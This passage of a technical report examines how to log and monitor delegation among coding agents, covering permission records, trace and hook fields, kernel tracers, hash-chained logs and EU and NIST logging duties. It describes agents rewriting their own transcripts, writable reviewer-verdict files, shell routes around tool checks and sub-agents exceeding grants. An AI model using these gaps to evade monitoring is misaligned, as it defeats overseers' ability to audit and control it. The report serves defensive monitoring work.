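To check event 3, the monitor looks up g2 in the record for event 2 and finds that g2 does not include fetch. Event 4 records that deploy was gained, but g3 does not cover deploy, and no earlier record shows that deploy-key-3 was issued to D. If the user had approved the deployment, the cause field would contain something like "approval a4, user, this call only", and the other fields would be the same.

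None of these records contains the user's prompt, the text of a report or the key itself. The monitor can evaluate both suspect events from identifiers and short lists of permissions.

### What a span tree leaves out

Developers often record agent activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs, measurements and traces from software. A trace consists of spans. Each span is a timed record of one operation, with a pointer to the operation that caused it, so the spans for one request form a tree. In the running example, the span for D's shell command would sit below T's call to start D, which would sit below O's call to start T.

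The tree shows which agent called which, but not the rights each caller granted. Suppose O gives T {read, test} in one run and {read, test, fetch} in another. If the agents make the same calls in both runs, the trees are identical, even though T was allowed to pass on fetch only in the second. A monitor that reads only the tree therefore cannot classify both runs correctly, by Ferrando's condition for exact monitoring.

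Permissions don't necessarily start and end with calls. A user's approval can outlast the call that prompted it, and a revocation can arrive while an operation is still running. An agent may also receive a permission from a peer, but its span has only one parent, so the parent link may not show where the permission came from. Developers can add grant identifiers to spans as extra fields, but they have to agree on the fields and fill them in.

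OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common field names so that different tools can read the same traces. According to Shah and Kathrotia, spans that follow these conventions contain times, component roles and tool call identifiers, but they lack labels for the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data and do not count how often an agent has used an approval. The field names still change. Anthropic notes that older versions of the conventions used a different name for the field for tokens written to a cache.

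Spans also arrive too late for a monitor that has to block actions. Software normally exports a span when the operation ends. T's call to start D ends after D returns, so the monitor would receive the spans for D's actions before the span for the call that started D. Claude Code adds a further delay by sending spans in batches, by default every five seconds. Traces are useful for an investigation, but a live monitor must receive start records and permission requests immediately.

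### Traces and events in Claude Code

Claude Code records most of the delegation tree if an administrator turns on tracing, a beta feature that is off by default. Anthropic lists an agent identifier and a parent identifier among the fields for model requests and tool calls. The first agent has neither identifier, an agent it starts directly has only its own, and agents further down have both.

In the running example, O's spans would have no identifiers, T's would have one and D's would have two, which is enough to rebuild the tree. But if an error removed the parent identifier from D's spans, they would have only one identifier, like T's, and D would look like a direct child of O. Giving O an explicit identifier would avoid this.

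An agent can also start another agent through the shell instead of the delegation tool. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the current span's identifier to shell commands. A second copy of Claude Code in non-interactive mode reads that identifier and attaches its spans below the first agent's, but an interactive session ignores it. Claude Code does not pass on its export settings, so the second copy exports nothing unless its own settings turn export on.

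Permissions appear mainly in a separate event stream. Soldani's November 2026 handbook lists permission decisions, mode changes, connections to outside tools and authentication among the events that organisations can export. The mode-change event is the closest to the records proposed above. It gives the old mode, the new mode and usually a trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut or the end of plan mode, but it omits the trigger when the change comes through Anthropic's software development kit. The event describes the session's mode, so it would not show a change to the grant of T alone.

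The record of an individual permission decision is less precise. Anthropic defines a source for each decision, such as the user, a hook or "config". If the user allows O to edit files for the rest of the session, Claude Code records the source as "user_temporary". It uses the same value for a one-time approval, so the record doesn't show how long the approval lasts.

In the interactive product, O's later edits under the same approval have the source "config". That value also covers company policy, project settings, the current permission mode and tools that Claude Code always treats as safe. The event does not indicate which of these applied, so a monitor cannot tell an edit that the user approved from one that a settings file in the repository allowed. Either a grant identifier on every decision or a separate value for each source would solve this.

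Claude Code also exports an event when a sub-agent finishes, which records the sub-agent's type, its running time, the number of tools it used and whether it ran in the background. The background field shows whether the caller waited, but the monitor needs this information before the event arrives. The event list has no matching entry for a sub-agent's start, so a monitor has to take the start from the tool call or a hook.

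Since version 2.1.274, administrators can also export a digest (a hash) of the managed settings, which are the rules an organisation imposes on its users. Two machines with the same digest run the same managed policy, so the digest works as a policy version for those settings. It does not cover the user's own rules or the project's.

### Hooks and transcripts in Claude Code

A hook is a command, web address or other handler that the harness calls at a set point, passing it a description of the event. Anthropic provides hooks for the start and end of a sub-agent, tool calls, permission requests and denials, and configuration changes. Hooks defined in the settings files also run inside sub-agents. A hook can run before a tool call, so it can supply information in time to block the call.

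The fields common to hooks include the session, the user's current prompt, and the agent's identifier and type. Some events also include the permission mode. Anthropic lists no parent identifier among the common fields. A tool call has the same identifier in hooks and traces, so a monitor can join the two later, but the trace may arrive too late for the monitor to decide whether D's call is allowed. The monitor should therefore record each sub-agent's parent in its own table when the sub-agent starts.

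Anthropic's Python kit for building agents requires the sub-agent's identifier on start and stop hooks but makes it optional on tool-call hooks. Code that reads these hooks should attribute a tool call without an identifier to the main session only if tracing or an earlier start record supports that.

The table compares the proposed fields with those that Claude Code supplies.

| Field | Traces and events | Fields common to hooks |
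|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Yes, except for the first agent | Yes, for sub-agents |
| Parent instance | Yes, from the second level of sub-agents down | No |
| Root task | An identifier for each user prompt | The same identifier |
| Depth | The monitor can count parents | No |
| Grant and parent grant | No | No |
| Policy version | Digest of managed settings, if turned on | No |
| Authority before and after | Old and new permission mode | Current mode, on some events |
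| Cause | Source of each decision and trigger of most mode changes | No |
| Credential identifier | No | No |
| Whether the caller waits | Yes, but only at completion | No |

The identifier for the root task changes with every prompt, so if a user sends three prompts during one repair, a monitor needs another field to connect the three identifiers. A resumed session keeps its session identifier but takes its sequence numbers from the new process, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the sequence number only to order events with the same time.

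The recorded user can also be misleading. When a signed-in developer starts a session, the events list that developer's account as the user for every tool call, including calls by sub-agents. In Claude Tag sessions, where people call Claude from a shared channel, Claude works under the organisation's identity, so the user fields do not show who made the request. With a direct API key, the record contains only a session identifier and an installation identifier, unless an administrator adds the person's name.

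Claude Code's transcripts contain more of the conversation than the events do, but they are a poor source for a live monitor. Anthropic warns that the harness writes the transcript file with a delay, so the file may lack the latest messages when a hook runs. The format is also internal and can change with any release.

### Codex and Copilot CLI

Codex CLI exports similar records of permission decisions. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event from April 2026 that contains the tool, the decision and its source. A query can list every shell command that a user approved in the last day, but its fields do not identify the agent instance or its grant. They would show that the user approved a command but not whether T or D ran it.

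Barbaste and colleagues found in Codex's source code that it had copied the names of Claude Code's hook events by July 2026. Codex can also import Claude Code sessions. Shared names make it easier to connect one monitor to both products, but developers still have to check that each event contains the same fields. A shared "subagent start" event is of little use if one product gives an instance identifier and the other gives only the agent's type.

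GitHub's Copilot CLI has this problem. Its hook for the start of a sub-agent receives the session, the time, the working directory, the transcript's location and the agent's name, but no identifier for the instance or its parent. If O started two testers, their start records could differ only in time, and the monitor could not match a later return to the right tester.

Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Desktop export the permission mode and the verdict of the classifier that reviews a call. An investigator can then tell apart calls approved by a person and calls approved by a model, even if the harness treated both as allowed.

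### Records of information moving through the harness

Shah and Kathrotia propose a broader set of records. They note that failures often begin when the harness moves information from one place to another, such as from a web page into the model's context. They call this a state transfer and distinguish eight kinds:

- reading a result from the environment
- assembling the model's context
- compacting an old conversation into a summary
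- writing to persistent memory
- merging or revising memories
- acting on the environment
- rolling back to an earlier state
- delegating to a sub-agent

At each transfer, the harness writes one record in a common format. The record contains the time and session, who acted and under what authority, the inputs and outputs, the checks the harness ran, and links to any saved state. The authority fields include the permission in use, any approval, and how many times an agent has acted on that approval. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes tampering easier to detect.

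For each delegation, the harness records the task, the permissions it passes to the sub-agent, and the origin of the information the sub-agent receives. When the sub-agent returns, the harness records the result and labels it in the same way. The harness can apply the subset test to the new permissions without a model.

Unlike a list of grants, these labels still apply after an agent has returned. A monitor of labelled flows, such as SEAgent, could use them to link O's write with a web page that D's report quoted.

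These records also show whether a user's limits survive compaction, in which the harness replaces early conversation with a summary. Suppose the user tells O not to deploy, and the summary omits that instruction. On one benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved an average of only 17 percent of users' constraints. Claude Code exports the token counts before and after compaction, but these don't show whether an instruction was lost. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness records each pinned constraint before compaction and checks for it afterwards.

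Their format lacks some fields that a delegation monitor needs. It has no separate fields for the parent instance, the depth or whether the caller waits, and it records the authority in force but not how that authority changed. A developer could add these fields to the delegation and action records and keep the proposed labels for everything else.

#### What missing records cost

Existing logs often lack the information needed for monitoring. Kekatos and colleagues replayed earlier agent runs through their temporal-logic monitor. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. As a result, general rules caught most chains of attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

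Shah and Kathrotia then compared three types of log on 240 runs. Half of the runs were harmless, and the rest contained six kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. These faults included sub-agents exceeding their permissions and agents reusing approvals after a rollback.

| Log | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans under OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
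| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State-transfer records, without model checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State-transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the span log, the monitor raised false alarms in 42 of 120 harmless runs. It flagged privileged actions that users had approved because the log kept no lasting record of approvals. This is direct evidence that a monitor needs a record of what caused each gain in authority.

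The detection rates for the new records are less informative than the effects of removing fields, because the researchers chose the faults, designed the fields that would reveal them, and injected the faults into controlled runs instead of observing live agents. Removing the links between pieces of information reduced the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Removing only the approvals and the links to saved server state reduced it to 65 percent. The exact figures depend on the mix of faults, but each group of fields revealed causes that the others did not.

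### Volume

Records can be small. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, a record averaged 524 bytes, and a delegation record was 530 bytes and took about 15 microseconds to write. At that size, a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. For the tree of 156 agents described earlier, recording a request, a start and a return for each agent would take about 248 kilobytes.

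Content takes far more. Claude Code can export full model requests, each of which contains the conversation up to that point. If each step adds 2 kilobytes and the harness never compacts the conversation, 100 requests contain

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes

or about 10 megabytes, although the conversation itself is only 200 kilobytes long. Storing each new message once and pointing to it from the records avoids this repetition. Screenshots are harder to reduce. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them for a thousand transfers takes between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes.

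Vaughan recommends keeping a random 10 percent of the data for routine monitoring, to limit the volume from a team of 50 engineers. But Vaughan also describes an organisation using the data to prove that every shell command had an approval. A sample cannot prove this, because the missing 90 percent may contain an unapproved command.

Sampling also removes records that a monitor needs to reconstruct the stack. To judge event 4, a monitor needs the start records of O, T and D and the record of the credential's use. If the exporter kept each record independently with a probability of 10 percent, it would keep all four in only one case in 10,000. Sampling whole traces at the same rate would preserve complete trees, but nine out of ten violations would still go unrecorded.

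Developers can sample only content and performance data, and keep every record of a delegation, approval or change of authority. If 50 engineers each ran five sessions a day with a thousand compact records per session, the total would be about 131 megabytes a day, which is small enough to keep in full.

### Privacy

Prompts and tool results can contain personal data, source code and passwords, so Claude Code leaves both out of its exports by default. It also replaces the names of many custom agents with "custom" and the names of tools from outside servers with "mcp_tool".

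These defaults omit some of what a monitor needs. If D deployed the software with a shell command, the default event would show an approved call to the shell but not the command. Since version 2.1.268, spans can also include the name of the first program in the command if that program, such as git, is on a fixed list, and "other" if it is not. This information still would not identify the deploy credential.

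An administrator can turn on logging of full tool details, but a logged command may contain the key itself. Anthropic warns that these details can be as sensitive as the session and should go only to a system approved to hold them. It is safer to record a separate credential identifier, which the service that issued the key can supply, so nobody has to search logged commands for secrets.

Other identifiers need similar care, because an ordinary hash does not hide a short or predictable value. Someone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. Anthropic gives this reason for exporting the digest of managed settings only when an administrator turns it on. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, so that a monitor can still match records but nobody without the key can test guesses, as with the codes in macaroons. They put the full text that a reviewer may need in a separate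 store with restricted access or encryption.

Images are an exception because a reviewer cannot tell from a keyed hash what was on the screen. The harness can crop a screenshot to the relevant part or black out personal data before saving it, but either choice may remove evidence, such as a planted instruction elsewhere in the image.

Retention limits can also make it impossible to trace an action to its source. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. If O saved a note from a planted web page to persistent memory, another session could act on the note after the original transcript was deleted. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the turns that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. A harness can copy those turns to the restricted store and delete them with the memory, so it doesn't have to keep the whole transcript.

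## Where to take the records and how to keep them trustworthy

The harness usually runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent's commands, so an agent with a shell may be able to edit the harness's records. Li and colleagues found that agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI refused the attempt only because a filter rejected the form of the command. The file itself was unprotected. Codex CLI also stored its reviewer model's verdicts in a file the agent could write to. A monitor therefore needs at least one source of records that the agent cannot alter.

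### Four places to observe an agent

Besides the harness, three places can supply records: a gateway, the identity and cloud providers, and the operating system. A gateway is a server that passes an agent's requests on to tools and outside services, much as SafeTree's proxies do for microservices. An identity provider issues credentials and records who received them, and a cloud provider's audit log lists the operations performed with those credentials. The operating system starts every process on the machine and handles its files and network connections.

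| Observation point | What it records | What it misses | Who can alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent instance, its parent and grant, tool calls and approvals | What a program does once the harness has started it | The user, and the agent if it can write to the log files |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, with their arguments and responses | Requests that take another route | The gateway's operator |
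| Identity provider or cloud audit log | Credentials issued, and operations performed with them | Actions on the agent's own machine, and which of several agents used a shared credential | Administrators of the identity service or cloud account |
| Operating system | Processes, file access and network connections | Grants, approvals and the purpose of an action | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |

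Event 4 of the running example leaves a different trace at each point. Suppose D finds the deploy credential in an environment variable and runs a release script from the shell:

```
harness    10:05:02  instance D, shell call c-88: ./release.sh
gateway    no entry
cloud log  10:05:04  deploy, credential deploy-key-3
system     10:05:02  process 4127 starts, parent: harness
           10:05:03  process 4127 connects to the deployment service
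```

The gateway has no entry because the script connects to the deployment service directly. D's name appears only in the harness's entry and the credential only in the cloud log, so the complete record of event 4 proposed earlier has to combine the two. The harness's entry also needs checking, because *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) showed that the command text a harness approves can differ from the command the shell executes.

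### Joining the records

To establish that D deployed the software, an investigator has to match the harness's entry to the one in the cloud log. The times are close, but T or another developer's agent may have run a command in the same two seconds. A reliable match needs a correlation identifier, a value that belongs to one action and appears in every record of it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm, in which a person must approve every external e-mail with an attachment before an agent sends it. The agent, the server that issues grants and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one e-mail, all three logs agree that a user approved a grant for that recipient and attachment, and that the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its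 own chat window, and the server's log contains no grant. If the server's log is complete, this e-mail broke the rule. A third e-mail has no correlation identifier in the agent's log, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can determine whether that e-mail complied.

In the running example, the harness can create the identifier c-88, but a static key does not carry it to the cloud. If the identity provider instead issues each agent instance its own short-lived token, the cloud log records the token's identifier, and the identity provider's record shows which instance received that token.

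A shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, breaks this link. If O, T, D and ten other developers' agents all deploy as "build-bot", the cloud log shows build-bot every time, and an investigator can only narrow a deployment down to the agents that were running at that moment.

Personal credentials can be just as misleading. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that security testers found several agents that held one user's credentials but accepted requests from any authorized user on the internal network. A service called by such an agent would record the owner of the credentials, even if another user gave the instruction.

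The harness, not the model, should supply the correlation identifier, because D could copy T's. The harness can attach it to requests that go through the gateway. For shell commands, the harness can record the number and start time of each process it launches, which connects call c-88 to process 4127 and its network connection. The start time matters because operating systems reuse process numbers. Matching the connection to the cloud log's entry still depends on timing unless D has its own credential.

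### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, the "always invoked" condition of a reference monitor, means that a system checks every access, whatever its route. Current coding agents often check individual tools instead. In Li and colleagues' tests, the web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address belonged to an internal machine, but a shell command reached the internal machine in both products and in Codex CLI. When a real model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent reached the machine in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one of five. Claude Code's agent never tried. A log kept by the web tool would have recorded none of the successful connections.

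Delegation has the same gap. Suppose D runs a shell command that starts a second coding agent, X. The harness creates an instance name, a grant and a start record only when an agent calls the delegation tool. D used the shell instead, so the harness records one shell call by D, and the delegation tree still ends at D. The monitor has no frame for X and never compares X's permissions with D's. Claude Code can pass a trace identifier to shell commands, as described earlier, but this helps only if X reads the identifier and exports its own records.

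One remedy is to watch for new processes. If the operating system reports that a coding agent has started below D's shell, the monitor can add X to the tree as D's child and limit it to D's grant. The other remedy is to close the routes around the gateway. NVIDIA recommends allowing only a short list of network connections, enforcing that limit outside the agent's reach, and keeping secrets out of the agent's environment. If only the gateway can fetch the deploy key and connect to the deployment service, D's script fails, and every legitimate deployment appears in the gateway's log.

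Network limits made the testers' work slower and less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent. They could still extract any credentials the agent had access to through the chat interface, so secrets still need separate protection. The limits also require upkeep, since a build may need to download files from many addresses.

Records cannot prove that no action bypassed all of them, as Zhao and colleagues state. Comparing the logs in both directions can reveal some actions that appear in one log but not another. If a deployment in the cloud log has no matching entry from the harness or gateway, either an identifier is missing or someone used an unrecorded route.

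### Tracing agents from the operating system

Linux's eBPF mechanism lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to record both the model's requests and their effects on the machine. The tracer reads messages between the agent and the model inside the agent's process, before encryption or after decryption. It also records the processes the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make.

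AgentSight joins the two streams by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether the event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether text such as a file name appears in both. A second model then looks for suspicious sequences. In one test, planted instructions led an agent that was building a program to send out a system file. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack. This was a single case, so it gives no error rate.

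These clues fail if an agent leaves a file that an unrelated process acts on hours later, because that process does not descend from the agent and far more than half a second has passed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with labels in the kernel. Each independent prompt gets a label, which the agent's processes inherit. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label and passes it to any process that later opens it. In two case studies, the labels connected later actions to the model interaction behind them. Labels can also spread to harmless work, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels mark too much or too little.

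*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) labels processes and files without reading the model's messages. The researchers compared its records with those of Langfuse, a tool that traces agent applications. Langfuse recorded prompts and model calls but lost track of the activity when an independent process read a file that the agent's script had written. Agent-Warden followed the file but recorded nothing about the prompts. It reproduced the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, although the researchers had designed that chain in advance. It also marks a parent process as influenced whenever a labelled child ends, even if the parent never uses the child's output.

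| Tracer | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | Three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | Three coding tasks, five runs each | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks as in the row above | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Synthetic process and file operations, 90 rounds | 0.2–3.5% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. With labelling turned off, one task appeared to run 0.1 percent faster with AgentLoupe than without tracing, which can only be random variation. The measurements still suggest that tracing adds little enough overhead to leave on for most coding work.

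Tracing also has to assign each event to the right agent. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own set of processes. In a test with 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 events was logged to the wrong session. Their method does not cover agents that share a machine without such isolation or that run inside a code editor. It also does not separate sub-agents within a session. If O, T and D share one harness process, only the harness's records can show which of them started a given shell.

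King and colleagues then trained detectors on 4,047 sessions. Detectors that used both kernel and application records generally did better than those that used either alone, because each kind revealed attacks that the other hardly showed. This supports collecting both, although the test covered only completed sessions with a single agent.

All these tracers need protection from the agent. Agent-Warden assumes that the attacker controls neither the kernel nor the program that loads the tracer. King and colleagues ran the sensor inside the agent's container, where a malicious agent might interfere with it. It is safer to run the sensor outside the container and send its records to another machine.

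### Tamper-evident logs

Li and colleagues call for a log of every tool call that lies outside the agent and accepts only additions. Software can make later changes to such a log detectable with a hash chain. The log stores each record *r*ᵢ with a hash that also covers the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, *i* is the record's number, ‖ joins values end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses this construction in an authorization service that runs on a different machine from the agent. A verifier checks the log by recomputing every hash from *h*₀ and looking for the first mismatch.

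Suppose the log holds the seven events of the running example, and someone changes D's grant in record 3 from {read, fetch} to {read}. The stored *h*₃ no longer matches the record. Replacing *h*₃ makes *h*₄ fail, and so on through *h*₇. But H is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute *h*₃ to *h*₇ and produce a valid chain. The verifier can detect this only if it has the original *h*₇ from another source. If the log uses a secret key in the hash, as macaroons do, an attacker also needs that key.

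An attacker can delete the end of the log even more easily. The first three records and their hashes still form a valid chain, so deleting records 4 to 7 removes D's use of the deploy credential without causing a mismatch. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that the result looks the same as a log that was always shorter. A verifier can detect the deletion only if it has *h*₇ or the number of records from somewhere the attacker can't change.

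Even then, the records written since the last stored hash are unprotected. If the harness sends its latest hash to another machine after every 100 records, an attacker who takes over after record 399 can delete records 301 to 399 unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) suggests that high-risk systems send the hash after every privileged action. For event 4, the harness would send it as soon as D used the credential.

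An intact chain with an independently stored final hash proves that the records' content and order have not changed since that hash was stored, but the records could have been false when they were written. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that an attacker who controls the machine can still write false new records. They also exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that never reaches the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. In the running example, the gateway's log could pass every check and still contain no record of the deployment.

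Their recorder added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 48 milliseconds per thousand events. It detected every edited, deleted or reordered record in their tests with no false alarms. This result is expected from the cryptography, so the tests mainly confirm that the code works.

An organisation can also keep a chain and still meet limits on how long it stores personal data. In aiAuthZ, each hash covers a digest of the content, not the encrypted content, so the service can erase the content after the retention period and a verifier can still check the chain.

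### Delegation across organisations

Suppose O belongs to a software firm, T to a testing company and D to a third company. Each company runs its own harness, and the software firm cannot read the other two companies' logs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as the problem of transitive monitoring. In its example, agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may have no contract with C, B may not want to reveal its supplier, and the three may use different monitoring protocols. The paper therefore proposes that B monitor C, sign a summary of C's performance and send it to A. A then checks how well B monitors C instead of checking C directly. When B delivers its finished work, it also passes on the signed statements from further down the chain.

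This works only if A has good reason to trust B's checks, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent party certify them. A signature shows who wrote a report and that nobody has changed it since, but B can sign a false report. B also has a reason to leave out C's violations, because under the same proposal A holds B liable for them. The risk grows as the chain gets longer. If three intermediaries each pass on 95 percent of the violations they learn of, and their failures are independent, the first party hears of about 86 percent (0.95³).

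The example report in the proposal gives a quality score and the computing time used, but no permissions. T's company could truthfully send such a report after event 4 without mentioning the deploy credential. For privilege monitoring, the report should also list the grant T gave D, the credentials D used and the actions the harness refused. Including the latest hash of T's log would make it harder for T's company to change the underlying records afterwards.

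The software firm also has its own cloud log, which neither partner writes and which records the deployment regardless of what T's company reports. If the firm gives each partner a separate credential, the log can show which partner's credential was used, though it can't distinguish T from D.

Bindschaedler and colleagues link the companies' logs directly. D's log stores T's identity, the scope of the authority T passed on, and the hash of T's own record of the delegation. If T's company later rewrites that record, its hash no longer matches the one in D's log. To settle a dispute, a company can use a Merkle tree to prove that one record belongs to its log without revealing the others. The tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. For 100 records, the proof needs about seven hashes.

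The companies still have to agree where to store the final hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues can publish one hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. For an internal audit, write-once storage is enough. A blockchain preserves only the hashes, so each company must still keep the records and be willing to disclose them.

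Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. If three companies each run their own layer, their contracts would have to name one company to do this. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit long chains by requiring an agent, at agreed points, either to accept full liability for everything further down or to stop and ask the human user to renew its authority. In the running example, T would face that choice before passing any work to D's company.

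## Logging duties in law and security standards

A contract can require a partner company to keep records, and in some cases the law does too. The EU AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, and US federal agencies must log certain privileged actions under NIST's security controls. Neither set of rules mentions sub-agents, though some newer guidance for agents does, but it is voluntary or unfinished.

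### The EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people to:

- notice that the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- monitor the system after it has gone on the market
- monitor the system while an organisation is using it

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops or commissions the system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it for professional purposes. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

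Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for known faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events to log.

Article 19 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. A deployer that relied on Claude Code's transcripts as its logs would therefore have to extend the default 30-day retention limit.

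The storage duty covers only logs "under their control", which limits it when agents belong to different companies. If O's firm cannot read the logs of the companies that run T and D, its duty does not cover those logs, and the firm would need a contract to obtain them.

None of the three articles mentions sub-agents, delegation or permission changes, but a privilege change may still fall under Article 12 indirectly. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the system's release that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Tool-set drift, such as a calendar agent later gaining access to payments, could qualify, and the log might then have to show when it happened. D's use of the deploy credential at event 4 is less likely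 to qualify, because it changes what one instance can do and not the system itself, though it could still be evidence of a risk.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The argument fits the purpose of Article 12, but the article's wording leaves room for a provider to disagree.

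#### Which systems, and from when

The logging duty applies to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and AI that forms part of a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk. Neither annex covers repairing a failing build, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 would normally not apply to the agents in the running example. The articles would apply if the same three agents screened job applicants.

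The EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports.

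The amendment does not seem to have changed what Article 12 requires, because the European Commission's *Article 12* page from before the amendment has the same wording as the version with the new dates.

### Standards for meeting Article 12

Two technical standards could give providers more detail on what to log. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that covers logging along with other topics. Neither was final as of June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments.

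The European draft matters more for the law because its drafters want it to become a harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the Act presumes that providers who follow one meet the requirements it covers. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists the draft's logging topics, which include using risk management to choose events, logging for monitoring by providers and deployers, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. A new grant of privileges to a sub-agent does not clearly belong to either group.

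VDE adds that the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, dates the international standard to 2026 and gives it a broad scope, covering common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft version also included an information model, which describes what log entries contain and how they relate. In January 2026, iTeh listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. That would leave providers of stand-alone systems less than six months before their duties begin.

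### Privileged actions in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, deals with privilege much more directly. US federal agencies must apply a selection of these controls to their systems, with more controls where a failure would do more damage. Private companies can adopt them voluntarily, and a contract may require them to.

Three controls are relevant to the running example. NIST includes the first two in its standard selections for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, and the third in all its standard selections.

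| Control | What it requires | Event 3: T gives D the fetch permission | Event 4: D uses the deploy credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Covered only if the agency treats granting permissions to agents as a privileged function | Covered if the agency treats deployment as a privileged function |
| AC-2(4) | Automatically audit the creation, modification, enabling, disabling and removal of accounts | Not covered if D runs under an existing account | Not covered, because no account changes |
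| AU-3 | State the type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identities in each record | The record need not include T's own grant | The record can name an account that D shares with other agents |

NIST's examples of privileged functions include disabling or altering security controls, creating accounts and managing cryptographic keys. If D switched the session to bypass mode, it would be disabling a control, so AC-6(9) would clearly apply. It is less clear whether deployment is a privileged function, and the agency has to decide.

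AC-2(4) works well for people, because an employee who gains new rights usually gets a new account or a change to an existing one. Current coding agents mostly skip that step, so when T starts D inside the developer's session, D can act without anyone creating an account for it. If the harness gave every instance its own account, event 3 would produce an audit entry, but a monitor would still have to compare D's permissions with T's. AC-2(4) would still not cover event 4, because D uses a credential that already exists.

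AU-3 sets a minimum for each record but does not decide which events need one. The deployment service could satisfy it at event 4 with this entry:

```
type      deployment
time      10:05:04
place     deployment service
source    developer's laptop
outcome   success
identity  build-bot
```

The entry contains all six elements, but it omits D, T and any grant, and it would look the same if the user had approved the deployment. A further control, AU-3(1), lets an agency require extra information in its records. This could include the agent instance, its parent and its grant, but the control does not require those details.

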